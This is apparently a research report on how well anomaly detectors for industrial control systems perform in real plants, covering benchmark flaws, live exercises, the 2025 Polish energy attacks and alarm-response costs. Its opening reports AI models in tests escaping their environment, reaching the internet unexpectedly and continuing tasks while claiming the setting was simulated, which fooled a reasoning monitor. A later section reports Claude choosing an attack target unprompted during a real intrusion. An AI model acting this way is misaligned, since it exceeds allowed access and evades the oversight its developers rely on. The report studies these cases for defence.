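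Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there would have been plenty of time to intervene earlier. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. It has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks flagged actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

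Anthropic also checked which monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably, though Anthropic had built them with the incidents in mind. The classifiers that screen a released model, Claude Fable 5, for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents, but Anthropic had deliberately left such safeguards off for the tests. The monitors that block dangerous actions by Anthropic's coding agent would have stopped two of the three.

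New monitors that review the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September they had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. A monitor that sees only commands and network traffic can't be misled by such explanations, but it may have difficulty telling an authorised test from a real attack.

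## Do detection rates measured on test data hold in a real plant?

Most published detection rates come from simulations, small test plants or a few recordings that many researchers share. The rates usually fall when a detector moves to a real plant, by an amount that depends on the detector and the attack. Real data are messier than simulated data, and some common scoring methods also make detectors look better than they are.

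### The same attacks on a simulator and a plant

Blakely's October 2026 study is the most direct comparison because it applied the same attacks to a simulator and a real plant. The simulator was the Tennessee Eastman process, a public model of a chemical plant with 53 channels (sensor readings and equipment commands). The real plant was a loop at Argonne National Laboratory that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels.

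Blakely altered recordings of normal operation rather than attacking the loop itself. The software described each attack by the roles instruments play in it. One attack, for instance, needs a flow to oscillate, a pressure that should respond and a pump signal that shouldn't. The software then matched these roles to instruments in each plant and scaled the changes to each instrument's normal range. Nine attacks fitted the sodium loop, and seven of them also fitted the simulator.

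Each attack had four levels of severity. The main results use the second mildest, in which false values can be far from normal but always stay within the channel's allowed range, so they don't trigger a limit alarm. Blakely (2026), in *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, explained that the values stay within this range because each reading can be acceptable by itself while the changes add up to something significant.

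Four of the 11 detectors were classical, including PCA and a detector based on rates of change. Two were neural networks, an autoencoder and a recurrent forecaster. The other five modelled how sensors depend on each other, three of them by learning causal relationships between them. Each detector trained on normal data from the plant or simulator it would monitor, with the same settings for the plant and the simulator. The false-positive rate was at most 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day.

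The table gives the share of attacked samples flagged by the best classical detector and the best neural one.

| Attack | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small changes that look like an operator's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
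| Related readings shifted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Growing noise and falling precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Replay of old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Averaged over the seven attacks, the best neural result fell from 0.49 on the simulator to 0.04 on the plant, the largest proportional drop of any group. The best causal result fell from 0.83 to 0.29. The best classical result stayed at 1.00 for five attacks and collapsed only for the oscillating flow, a drop the study doesn't explain.

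The results in the classical columns look somewhat better than they should, because they show the best of four detectors for each attack, while the neural columns show the best of only two. A site wouldn't know beforehand which detector would work against the next attack. It could run all four classical detectors, but that might cause up to 12 false alarms a day.

Operators may still notice an attack when the detection rate per sample is low. If the flow oscillated for an hour, the plant would record 120 samples, and a detector with a rate of 0.06 would flag about seven of them. Operators used to three false alarms a day would probably investigate. At a rate of 0.01, the detector would flag only about one sample, which would look like any other false alarm.

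### Why a detector can miss a constant offset

Blakely's detector based on rates of change did no better than chance on constant offsets. Suppose four successive flow readings are 50.1, 49.8, 50.0 and 50.3. They change by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.3. If an attacker adds 5 to every reading, they become 55.1, 54.8, 55.0 and 55.3, and the changes are the same. The detector also scored how the changes varied and how widely recent readings were scattered, but a constant offset doesn't affect these either once it is under way.

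In the plant, the same detector perfectly separated four other attacks from normal data. Averaging its results over all the attacks would have made it look fairly good and hidden that it was useless against this one.

### Does the ranking carry over?

Detection rates from a simulator are too high, and they are only partly reliable for choosing between detectors. At the 0.1% false-positive rate, about 22% of detector pairs ranked in the opposite order on the plant from the simulator, compared with the half or so expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

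Even this partial agreement is uncertain, because there were only ten detectors to rank at that rate. Blakely shuffled the detectors' names to see how often chance would produce agreement as strong as that observed, averaged over five false-positive rates. This happened in about one in 41 shuffles when the results included all four severity levels, but in about one in six when they included only the second mildest. Blakely therefore claims a positive association but does not claim that it is statistically significant.

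The ranking of detectors changed more from attack to attack than from simulator to plant. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the typical agreement between the rankings for two different attacks was 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator. The agreement between the simulator and plant rankings for the same attack was typically 0.60. This suggests that a site choosing a detector should consider which attacks a test included at least as carefully as how closely the test plant resembled its own.

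### What the Argonne study can't settle

The simulator models a chemical plant and the real loop circulates sodium, so the study doesn't show whether detection fell because the data were real or because the process was different. The attacks altered only things that both plants have, such as temperatures, pressures, flows and the commands that control them, which makes the comparison fairer. Running the detectors on a simulation of the sodium loop would help separate the two explanations.

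The test period also fell within the training period. Each detector had been trained on the clean version of the readings that Blakely altered, so the results don't show how well it would work on data recorded after training. This may affect neural networks more than classical detectors because they fit their training data more closely, but Blakely didn't measure the effect.

Nobody had tuned the neural networks for the plant either. The autoencoder compressed 143 channels into four numbers, and a larger autoencoder might have done better.

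None of the attacks were tailored to the detectors, and detection rates would probably be lower against an attacker who adapted to them. The attacks were also edits to a recording, so the plant's controllers couldn't respond to them. In a running plant, the controllers' response might reveal an attack or partly cancel it out.

### Thirty methods on real distillation data

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of process faults, found a similar gap. It tested 26 deep-learning methods and four classical ones on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and on two pilot-plant distillation processes. Its supporting data add a third real process, which used water.

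Each of the 30 methods was scored from 0 to 1 by the area under its precision–recall curve. The score is high if most alarms are real even when the threshold is low enough to catch most anomalies. The methods averaged 0.91 on the simulator and 0.49, 0.38 and 0.22 on the three real processes. The lowest score on the simulator, 0.70, was higher than the best score on any real process, 0.60.

Faults look different in real data than in simulated data. In one simulated fault, the pressure drops sharply, overshoots, and settles at a new average after several swings. In a fault from the water process, the pressure falls and becomes more variable for a while, then returns to normal.

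Part of the drop may come from the scoring. Hartung and colleagues treat that entire simulated run as faulty, but only part of the water run. A detector that guesses at random gets a score equal to the share of anomalous samples, so the same detector will usually score lower where anomalies are rarer. Blakely's results don't have this problem because they are reported as false-positive and detection rates, which don't depend on how common attacks are.

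The ranking of methods by F1 was also unstable. One recurrent forecaster came 28th of 30 on the simulator, first on two of the real processes, and 28th on the third. In 2023, Hartung, Franks and colleagues had concluded from a benchmark that used only the simulator that reconstruction methods, such as autoencoders, were the best choice. On the real data, reconstruction methods had the lowest average F1 of six types, at 0.48, because two of them were very weak. Without those two, the average would be 0.55, and the other types averaged 0.53 to 0.56, so a method's type was almost no guide to how well it would work on these processes.

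*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) reports that new methods for finding defects in images of manufactured goods often fail in production too, partly because the usual test images show artificial defects photographed in a laboratory.

### How scoring can inflate results

Suppose the imaginary waterworks tests three detectors on one day of data, with a sample every 30 seconds. A two-hour attack covers 240 of the 2,880 samples. The first detector never raises an alarm. The second flags about one sample in 100 at random, including two from the attack and 26 normal ones. The third, a real detector, flags the last 60 samples of the attack and three normal ones.

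| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | F1 with point adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 91.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Flags samples at random | 90.8% | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Real detector | 93.6% | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Accuracy is the share of all samples that a detector classifies correctly. It is high for all three detectors because most samples are normal. Most samples in the SWaT recording are also normal, and Lamberts and colleagues calculated that a detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 88% on it.

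Point adjustment counts every sample of an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. The reasoning is that operators respond to an attack as a whole, so one alarm may be enough. But a detector that flags samples at random will almost certainly hit an attack of 240 samples at least once, and it then gets credit for all of them. In a test in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026), random scores reached an F1 of 0.89 with point adjustment. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives a worked example in which the adjustment raises one detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

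Point adjustment also hides detection delay. The real detector in the table has a nearly perfect adjusted score, but it first flagged the attack after 90 minutes, twice as long as the tank in the earlier example took to overflow.

Scoring each sample separately also has a drawback, because long attacks count for more than short ones. In the SWaT recording, a single attack accounts for 63% of the attacked samples. In a comparison of published detectors by Lamberts and colleagues, a neural network that detected most of the other attacks missed this one and scored very poorly by sample. There is no evidence that the long attack was more dangerous than the others.

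Researchers have proposed alternatives to point adjustment, but some of these can also be misleading. The affiliation score gives credit for alarms close in time to an attack. A detector that raised alarms at random beat two published detectors on SWaT when measured by the affiliation version of F1.

Plotting alarms over time can reveal problems that are not visible in a single score. One detector that uses learned invariants scored best on many metrics, but a plot showed that it raised so many brief false alarms that Lamberts and colleagues considered it the least usable of the group.

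### Choosing settings with the test data

A researcher who can see the attacks in a test can choose a threshold that separates them from normal data. Suppose a detector's score peaks at 7.0 during an attack and never exceeds 6.5 on normal test data. A threshold of 6.8 then catches the attack without a false alarm. A waterworks with no recording of an attack must set its threshold from normal data alone. If a storm last spring pushed the score to 7.5, the plant might choose a threshold of 8.0 and miss the same attack.

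Wolsing and colleagues found signs of such tuning in published results. The detector with learned invariants found 79% of the attacked samples on SWaT and 47% on WADI in its published results, but when Wolsing and colleagues tried random settings, the medians were 70% and 20%. For a simple detector with learned limits, which its developers said they had not tuned, the published results were close to the medians for random settings.

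Settings that work at one plant may not help at another. Wolsing and colleagues took the ten best settings for each detector on one of three water datasets and applied them to the other two. The typical F1 score was 0.18 below the best possible, and on average the transferred settings did no better than random ones.

A random split of the data causes a similar problem for detectors that train on examples of attacks, because samples of the same attacks end up in both the training set and the test set. A real plant would face attacks that were not in the training data. On the gas-pipeline data, one classifier learned to recognise an attack from three samples because the attack used a command that never appears in normal traffic, which a simple rule could also have caught. For an attack that falsified sensor readings, the detection rate kept rising as the researchers added more samples of the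 same attack, which is consistent with the memorisation described earlier.

Researchers can also inflate a score by running a detector many times and reporting only the best run. Lyu measured this effect for detectors that guess at random, using 250 recordings from a public archive. A single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's affiliation score on 11% of the recordings. The best of three attempts did so on about a quarter of them, and the best of 41 on 98%. The area under the precision–recall curve was much harder to inflate. On that measure, even the best of 41 random attempts came within 10% of the best real detector's score on only 8% of recordings. Lyu recommends reporting a single run, or at least stating how many runs there were.

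### How common are these problems?

Lamberts and colleagues reviewed 609 papers published up to 2021 that proposed detectors for industrial systems. On average, the papers tested their detectors on 1.3 datasets, and 509 papers used only one. Only a third used any public data, so outsiders usually couldn't repeat the test. On average, the papers compared their detectors with 0.5 others, although at least six earlier detectors had typically been tested on the same data using the same metric.

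About 90% of the scores in these papers treated each sample separately, and only 48 papers reported how long detection took. More than a quarter gave no numerical score at all. Most of the papers couldn't have revealed whether their detectors would fail in a real plant, and the review can't show how many would. The review is also five years out of date, and the share of tests using public data was rising at the end of the period it covered.

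More recent papers may still be optimistic about false alarms. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) sets its threshold on separate validation data, which is better than using the test data. It describes a false-positive rate of 1.14% as relatively low, but at one decision every 30 seconds, that rate would produce about 33 false alarms a day.

### Are neural detectors worth using?

On the usual test data, neural networks have often performed little or no better than PCA, although their ability to learn curved relationships and sequences should give them an advantage in complicated processes. In *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024), Sarfraz and colleagues found that simple baselines such as PCA did better than complex neural networks on SWaT, WADI and a set of recordings from computer servers. In *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (2026), Alves, Martins and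 colleagues ran a well-known neural detector and PCA 100 times on data from each of 28 servers. PCA performed about as well overall, and could do better when results were scored without point adjustment.

Neural networks did better in other comparisons. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the data, had an F1 of 0.42 on SWaT, compared with 0.35 for PCA. On WADI, PCA had the higher F1, 0.33 to 0.29, but the network was ahead on both datasets by a score based on the precision–recall curve. The affiliation score reversed the order on SWaT, with 0.12 for the network and 0.62 for PCA, but random guessing scored 0.69.

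In Hartung and colleagues' results, the best deep method had an F1 0.04 to 0.07 higher than the best classical one on all three real processes. This comparison favours deep learning because it uses the best of 26 deep methods but the best of only four classical ones. Blakely's comparison favours the classical group in much the same way. The four classical methods had the highest average area under the precision–recall curve of the six types of method, although the differences were small.

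How steadily a plant runs may matter more than these averages. Blakely divided the sodium loop's record into 2,796 segments, of which 96.4% were steady operation and none were startups or shutdowns. A fixed description of normal operation works well under these conditions. Normal operation keeps changing in a plant that often starts up, shuts down or switches products, and Blakely expects neural networks to do better than classical detectors there.

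*Industrial batch process online fault detection using machine learning* (Pennington, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) fits this expectation. It studies a batch process, which goes through a full cycle for every batch, and reports that the methods detected faults faster and more robustly than typical PCA on real industrial data. The study covers faults in one process, so it only modestly supports using neural networks against attacks.

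In two timing runs at Argonne, neural networks took about as long to score data as the classical detectors, and the causal detectors were the slowest, so computing time is not a strong reason to avoid neural networks. But someone has to retrain and recheck a detector at each new plant, and this work is harder to justify for a neural network if PCA finds the same attacks. A plant that mostly runs steadily could reasonably start with PCA and add a neural network only if it catches attacks in the plant's own data that PCA misses.

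### Testing a detector on a plant's own data

A site can measure false alarms safely by running a detector for a while without showing its alarms to operators. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a week would produce about 20 false alarms. If they were independent, chance alone would make the estimated rate uncertain by about a fifth. A site that could tolerate only one false alarm a month would need years of data for the same precision. A trial in a quiet week also doesn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms during storms, maintenance or other conditions that didn't occur that week.

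The site can estimate its detection rate by adding artificial attacks to its own recordings, as Blakely did, but using weeks the detector wasn't trained on. In *Benchmarking IoT Time-Series AD with Event-Level Augmentations*, Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues (2026) add sensor dropouts, drift, noise and time shifts to existing data, then score detectors on whole events and how early they flag each one. For the waterworks, useful results would be the number of attacks found, the time to the first alarm and the number of false alarms a day.

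Operators will find it hard to know in advance how much normal data a detector needs for training. In Wolsing and colleagues' tests, most detectors did nearly as well on SWaT with half the training data, but two did noticeably worse on WADI with only slightly less. The site could train its detector on increasing amounts of data and see whether the results level off. It would still need an exercise on running equipment to see how controllers and staff respond to an attack, because edited recordings can't show this.

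## What have live exercises and real incidents shown?

In a live exercise, invited teams choose how to attack running equipment while detectors monitor it. Real intruders have weeks or months to prepare, and staff don't know an attack is coming.

### The exercises at SWaT

iTrust has held attack exercises at its SWaT test plant since 2016. One of the best-documented detectors in them is Water Defense, which Adepu and Mathur built from hand-written invariants. The results therefore concern a rule-based detector, and a model that learned from data might have done better or worse.

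*Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) describes the first event, in July 2016, when six teams had three hours each with the water treatment plant. Adepu and Mathur list 18 attacks that achieved their aims. The detector, Water Defense, immediately caught ten of them. Six of the eight it missed did not disturb the treatment process during the exercise. The other two were within its scope, but no rule covered them. In one, a team ran two chemical dosing pumps when only one should have been on, and the detector had no rules about water chemistry.

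Adepu and Mathur then added rules and set up a second copy of the detector. The original ran inside the controllers, while the new copy applied the same rules to data from the historian. The next event took place on 8 and 9 June 2017, according to *SUTD Security Showdown (S3-17) Event Report* (Furtado, Goh and colleagues, 2017). Each of the five teams had eight hours to prepare and two hours to attack. The organisers gave them public papers on how the defences worked, and awarded more points for attacks that got past more defences.

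| Target | Attacks | Caught by the copy in the controllers | Caught by the copy at the historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pumps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter pressure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tank levels | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chemical dosing | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Data in the historian | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Operators' displays | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Controller communications | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Links between sensors and controllers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
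| **Total** | **31** | **21** | **24** |

The historian copy detected everything the controller copy did, plus the three attacks that altered data in the historian, because the altered data never reached the controllers. The controller copy therefore added no detections in this exercise. It could still be useful against an attacker who disturbs the process and sends the historian false data to hide it. Adepu and Mathur recommend running both.

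Both copies missed all four attacks on the links between sensors and controllers, such as pulling out a cable. The attacks lasted only a few seconds, and the controllers kept using the last values they had received. Adepu and Mathur think the detectors would probably have caught a longer interruption, but the exercise didn't test this.

Before the exercises, Adepu and Mathur had attacked the plant themselves, and Water Defense had caught 33 of 37 attacks, or 89%. Across the two exercises, the copy in the controllers caught 31 of 49, or 63%. It caught 31 of the 40 attacks it was meant to detect, or 78%. The plant was the same and the rules were at least as good, so most of the drop probably came from the outsiders' choice of attacks. Developers tend to test a detector against attacks they have thought of, and they have usually written rules for those.

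The exercises provide less evidence about false alarms. The judges recorded only attacks that achieved their aims, so nobody checked the alarms that went off during failed attempts, and some of those may have been false. Adepu and Mathur observed no false alarms during normal operation after the 2017 event, but they don't say how many hours this covered. One of the plant's valves sometimes opened late, and they wouldn't count an alarm it set off as false, because their detector can't distinguish a fault from an attack. A security team that had to investigate the valve might well count that alarm as false.

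### Larger exercises and tests of working organisations

The exercise grew quickly. In 2020, according to an iTrust newsletter (2025), 84 attackers in 17 teams faced the detectors of ten defence teams for 88 hours over nine days. The attackers launched 82 initial attacks and 2,657 updated ones. About 98% targeted the plant's computers and networks, and the rest targeted the physical process.

The defence teams generated 77,180 alerts, or about 15 per team every ten minutes. Under the guidance for control rooms, more than ten in that time is very likely unacceptable. This suggests that a person watching one of these detectors would have struggled to keep up during a heavy attack. The total doesn't show how many alerts were false, since one attack can cause many alerts. SUTD's *CISS 2026* (2026) lists 70 attack teams for this year's exercise.

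All these figures come from a test plant on days with many attacks. An operator deciding whether to buy a detector would also want alarm counts from a working waterworks or substation over months when little happened. Few such counts, if any, seem to be public, so the false-alarm rates in published studies have largely not been confirmed in long-term use.

Tests of working organisations have so far concentrated on their office networks. In 2026, the American agency CISA had teams break into two infrastructure organisations, one in the water sector. SC Media's *CISA red team finds critical infrastructure vulnerabilities* reports that the teams took full control of both organisations' internal networks and got into their cloud systems. Only one organisation noticed. Two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that an intruder can take over an organisation's internal network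 unnoticed.

### The attacks in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snow and frost, attackers struck several energy sites in Poland. The national incident-response team, CERT Polska, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report* in January 2026. It covers attacks on a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million people, at least 30 wind and solar farms, and a manufacturer. The team's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August, also covers a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 people.

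At the large heat plant, the attacker tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys files, on computers across the network. Antivirus software did not detect it, but endpoint security software, which watches what programs do on each computer, stopped it after it had started on more than 100 machines. The endpoint software used decoy files that trigger an alert when a program starts to change them. The attacker tried a slightly different version the same day. It also failed, but the attacker overwrote parts of some server disks by other means.

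This was malware detection on ordinary computers, and the attacker wasn't trying to fool an AI model. A decoy file doesn't need AI to work. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to change one, so false alarms should be rare. Decoy files therefore largely avoid the problem that makes most alarms from anomaly detectors false.

The wiper was the last step of a much longer intrusion. CERT Polska traced the first suspicious activity at the plant to between March and May 2025. The endpoint software detected a likely attempt to steal passwords shortly before an intruder copied the database of the organisation's user accounts in July. Despite this detection, an intruder was active in the network again late in the year, though CERT Polska could not confirm that it was the same one. Much of the activity resembled normal work because the intruder used the same remote-access tool as the staff and, in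 the earlier period, mostly kept to business hours.

The time to detection at this plant depends on whether it is measured from the wiper's launch or from the first intrusion. The software reacted soon enough after the launch to stop the wiper, but an intruder may have had access for most of a year by then.

At the wind and solar farms, the attacker disabled the equipment that connected the sites to the grid operators. The operators lost contact with the sites and could no longer control them remotely. The sites kept generating electricity, so an anomaly detector that monitored only power output would have missed the attack. The wiper that had failed at the heat plant damaged control computers at some sites. Others escaped damage because they didn't use the default password.

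These sites had warning signs too. On 8 December, the attacker changed settings on control computers, for example by adding a firewall rule with the harmless-looking name "Microsoft Update". On Christmas Day, the attacker scanned the network and tried to log in at every site that used one manufacturer's controllers. CERT Polska found this in logs after the attack.

The smaller heat plant is the most instructive case for detection. At about seven in the morning, its steam turbine and water treatment system stopped. Staff began restoring them about half an hour later and kept the outage short, so no customer lost heat or power. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so staff assumed the contractors had made a mistake. The plant reported the event to CERT Polska only for information.

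CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks that day. Its investigation took more than three months and confirmed that an intruder had switched the controllers off and locked them with a password. The intruder was still in the network when staff began repairs and stayed for more than two and a half hours afterward.

The plant's staff had noticed the effect almost at once, but they attributed it to maintenance and missed the attack. Maintenance records are usually a good way to explain an odd reading, but a waterworks could make the same mistake if it let a language-model agent close any alert that coincided with scheduled maintenance. The agent would need to check that the listed work could have caused that particular alert.

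The attacker had begun exploring this plant's network on 18 December, 11 days before the turbine stopped. Logs recorded failed firewall logins, a scan of the internal network on 21 December and connections to three industrial controllers on 25 December. All of this came through a controller that exchanged data with the grid operator. A network detector trained on this controller's normal connections would probably have raised an alarm at the scan, eight days before the damage. A detector that monitored the physical process would have helped much less, because nothing suggests that the steam and water behaved abnormally before the controllers stopped.

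CERT Polska now advises operators to monitor this kind of connection for unusual traffic and to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* adds that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran old software that kept its logs through a factory reset. Without those logs, or the other attacks on the same day, the contractors might still be getting the blame.

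### How quickly do operators notice intruders?

Surveys cover many more incidents than detailed investigations do, but in much less depth. The SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, surveys industrial security workers every year. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) gives the 2025 results. SANS presented the next survey in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) report its main figures.

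| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 330 | 696 |
| Had an incident in the past year | 22% | 34% |
| Incidents detected within 24 hours | 49% | 41% |
| Respondents with full visibility of an attack's stages | 13% | 13% |

In 2025, 27% of incidents were detected within six hours and another 22% within a day. About 17% took more than a month to detect, and for 13% the respondent didn't know how long detection took. These percentages cover only about 73 organisations, because the other respondents hadn't reported an incident.

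There is only weak evidence for Help Net Security's claim that 2026 was the first year in which detection became slower. With samples of this size, a difference as large as the one between 49% in 2025 and 41% in 2026 would appear about one time in four even if nothing had changed. The article gives the 2025 figure as more than half, not the 49% in Christopher's report. Leaving out incidents with an unknown detection time would raise the 49% to 56%. If SANS also left out such incidents when calculating the 2026 figure, the slowdown is more likely to be real.

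The rise in incidents from 22% to 34% is too large to be chance. There may have been more attacks, operators may have become better at finding them, or a different mix of organisations may have answered the survey.

These results leave out attacks that nobody noticed, because those attacks have no detection time. If the organisations in the 2026 survey had missed as many attacks as they found, the true share detected within a day would be about 20% instead of 41%. The smaller Polish heat plant, for example, would probably have reported no attack if surveyed in January 2026.

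The type of attack also affects how easily operators notice it. Ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, was involved in 38% of the 2025 incidents. Victims soon notice it once it runs, even without a detector. Stealthy attacks on sensor readings have no such obvious sign, and the survey contains little evidence about how quickly operators would notice one.

Studies of publicly disclosed attacks give a much gloomier picture. Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory studied 27 incidents from 2000 to 2022. The early phase of these attacks lasted 185 days on average, according to Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). A few very long intrusions can raise an average sharply, and incidents that become public are probably more serious than most, so the two sources can both be right. The same study counted an average of 430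 observable traces per incident in the early phase and rated 205 of them as easy to perceive, so a lack of evidence was probably not the main reason the intruders stayed hidden for so long.

Operators can only find such traces where they collect data. In the 2025 survey, 20% of respondents reported full detection coverage for site-wide systems (level 3), 10% reported it for supervisory systems (level 2), and 6% reported it for sensors and controllers (levels 0 and 1), where an attacker would falsify a reading or stop a pump.

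When too little data is recorded, responders may never learn how far an intrusion went. In May 2025, intruders broke into a US utility and used stolen credentials to move through its network. Responders couldn't establish whether the intruders had moved towards the OT systems because neighbouring networks had recorded too little telemetry, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026), which reports findings from the industrial security company Dragos.

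Detection products made for industrial systems found 38% of the incidents in the 2026 survey, more than any other method. This is a reason to buy one, but companies that sell such products help pay for the research. OPSWAT (2025), a security vendor, sponsored the 2025 survey, and SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) also acknowledges sponsors. Vendors benefit from findings that make plants look poorly protected, but SANS reported improving detection in 2025, which does little to help sell detectors. Self-reporting may distort the results more than sponsorship does, because respondents judge their own work and many can only estimate when an intrusion began.

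### Attacks on AI models

There appear to be no public cases of a monitor catching an attack on an AI model in critical infrastructure in real time. The attackers in the Polish incident targeted computers, controllers and network equipment. During tests in 2026, AI agents intruded into outside companies' systems, but nobody had attacked the models themselves.

Attackers have used AI in several real attacks. CERT Polska believes that a language model probably wrote part of the wiper used against the Polish manufacturer. That part was meant to save time by overwriting only portions of each file, but it ran more slowly than overwriting everything would have. AI was more useful to intruders who broke into a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, they used Claude and GPT models to write tools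 and explore the network. Claude identified a gateway to the plant's operational systems as a promising target without being told to look for one. The intruders failed to get through it, and Dragos found no evidence that they had compromised the operational systems.

Evasions of commercial AI security products are better documented, mostly because researchers have demonstrated them. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes two well-known examples from 2019. The security company Skylight Cyber got nearly 90% of a sample of 384 malicious programs past Cylance's AI-based malware detector. Other researchers got malicious emails past Proofpoint's email filter. Both products were already in use by customers, so these results are more realistic than those for laboratory models. But neither demonstration took place in a plant, and a catalogue of successful evasions can't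 show how often attempts fail.

The lack of infrastructure cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. For a case to become public, someone has to notice that something is wrong, recognise it as an attack, work out that the AI model was the target and then publish the finding. The attack on the smaller Polish heat plant almost went unrecognised, even though the turbine had stopped. A dosing model that recommended slightly too little coagulant for a few weeks would be much easier to overlook.

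Little can be concluded from having no publicly known cases of attacks on AI models in infrastructure. If one in 20 attacks became public, which is a guess, there would be a nearly even chance that none of the first 14 had become known, and a 5% chance that none of the first 58 had.

The lack of publicly reported detections doesn't show whether monitors work. There would be none if nobody had attacked, if monitors had missed every attack, or if operators had caught some attacks and not disclosed them. There also appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker damaging a plant by fooling its AI, so the public record doesn't show that monitors have failed either.

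Attackers have had easier options, which may partly explain the lack of reported attacks on AI systems. In Poland, they used default passwords and remote access without a second login check, then sent commands directly to the equipment. Misleading a model that only advises an operator would have taken more work, with a less certain result.

That could change as plants give AI more control. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports another SANS survey, from December, in which 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI for automation or process control. Of the systems already in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to control systems, and respondents weren't sure about another 26%. An attacker who misled one of these models might be able to move equipment without an operator's approval.

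Few operators have tested their defences against attacks on AI systems. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey, sponsored by two security vendors, in which just over a third of respondents had controls to protect their AI tools from manipulation or tampering. Only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

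## What should happen once an alarm sounds?

Most alarms from an anomaly detector are false, but a real one may leave little time to prevent harm. Operators can therefore start with a mild response and escalate as the evidence of an attack grows.

### Six responses, from mild to severe

The mildest response is to log the alarm, with the readings and the AI's output at that moment, and do nothing else. A false alarm then does almost no harm, but a real attack continues. The log can still help investigators later, as one router's records did in Poland.

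An operator can also check the suspect reading against an independent sensor or a manual measurement. A false alarm then wastes a few minutes of work, but harm can build up during the check if the attack is real.

If the check takes too long, the waterworks can replace the dosing model's suspect input with a substitute, such as the last trusted turbidity reading. Waiting would let a false reading continue to distort the dose. But if the alarm is false and a storm arrives, the old reading will soon be badly wrong.

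A plant can respond to an alarm by handing control from the AI back to conventional automation or to a person. At the waterworks, an operator would set the dose from the old reference table. This protects against a corrupted model, but the table also needs a turbidity value, so if the turbidity reading is false, the operator still has to replace it. After a false alarm, the plant pays for extra staff time and reacts more slowly to changes in the river.

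Isolating equipment means disconnecting a controller or part of the network from the rest. This stops a remote intruder from sending new commands, but any program the intruder has already changed keeps running. Operators may also be unable to monitor the equipment, which is a serious drawback if the alarm was false. Production can continue if the local controllers can work alone. The Polish wind and solar farms kept generating after the attacker cut their connections.

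Shutting down a plant prevents most further physical damage, but if the alarm is false, the shutdown causes an unnecessary outage. Shutting down also isn't always safe. A waterworks with full tanks can keep supplying a town for hours after it stops, but a heating plant can't stay off for long in a hard frost.

### A rule for choosing

If $p$ is the probability that an alarm comes from a real attack, $C$ the cost of a response, and $R$ the harm that a real attack would still do despite the response, then

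$$\text{expected cost} = C + pR$$

The best response is the one with the lowest expected cost. It is worth moving from response 1 to the more severe response 2 when

$$p\,(R_1 - R_2) > C_2 - C_1$$

The table applies this rule to the imaginary waterworks, with invented costs. Each response includes the milder ones where they still make sense, and $R$ includes the harm done while staff carry out the response.

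| Response | Cost each time | Harm left if the attack is real | Cheapest when the chance of an attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | $0 | $1,000,000 | below 1 in 32,000 |
| Check an independent sensor | $25 | $200,000 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 290 |
| Ignore the suspect input | $200 | $150,000 | 1 in 290 to 1 in 60 |
| Return to conventional control | $1,000 | $100,000 | 1 in 60 to 1 in 9 |
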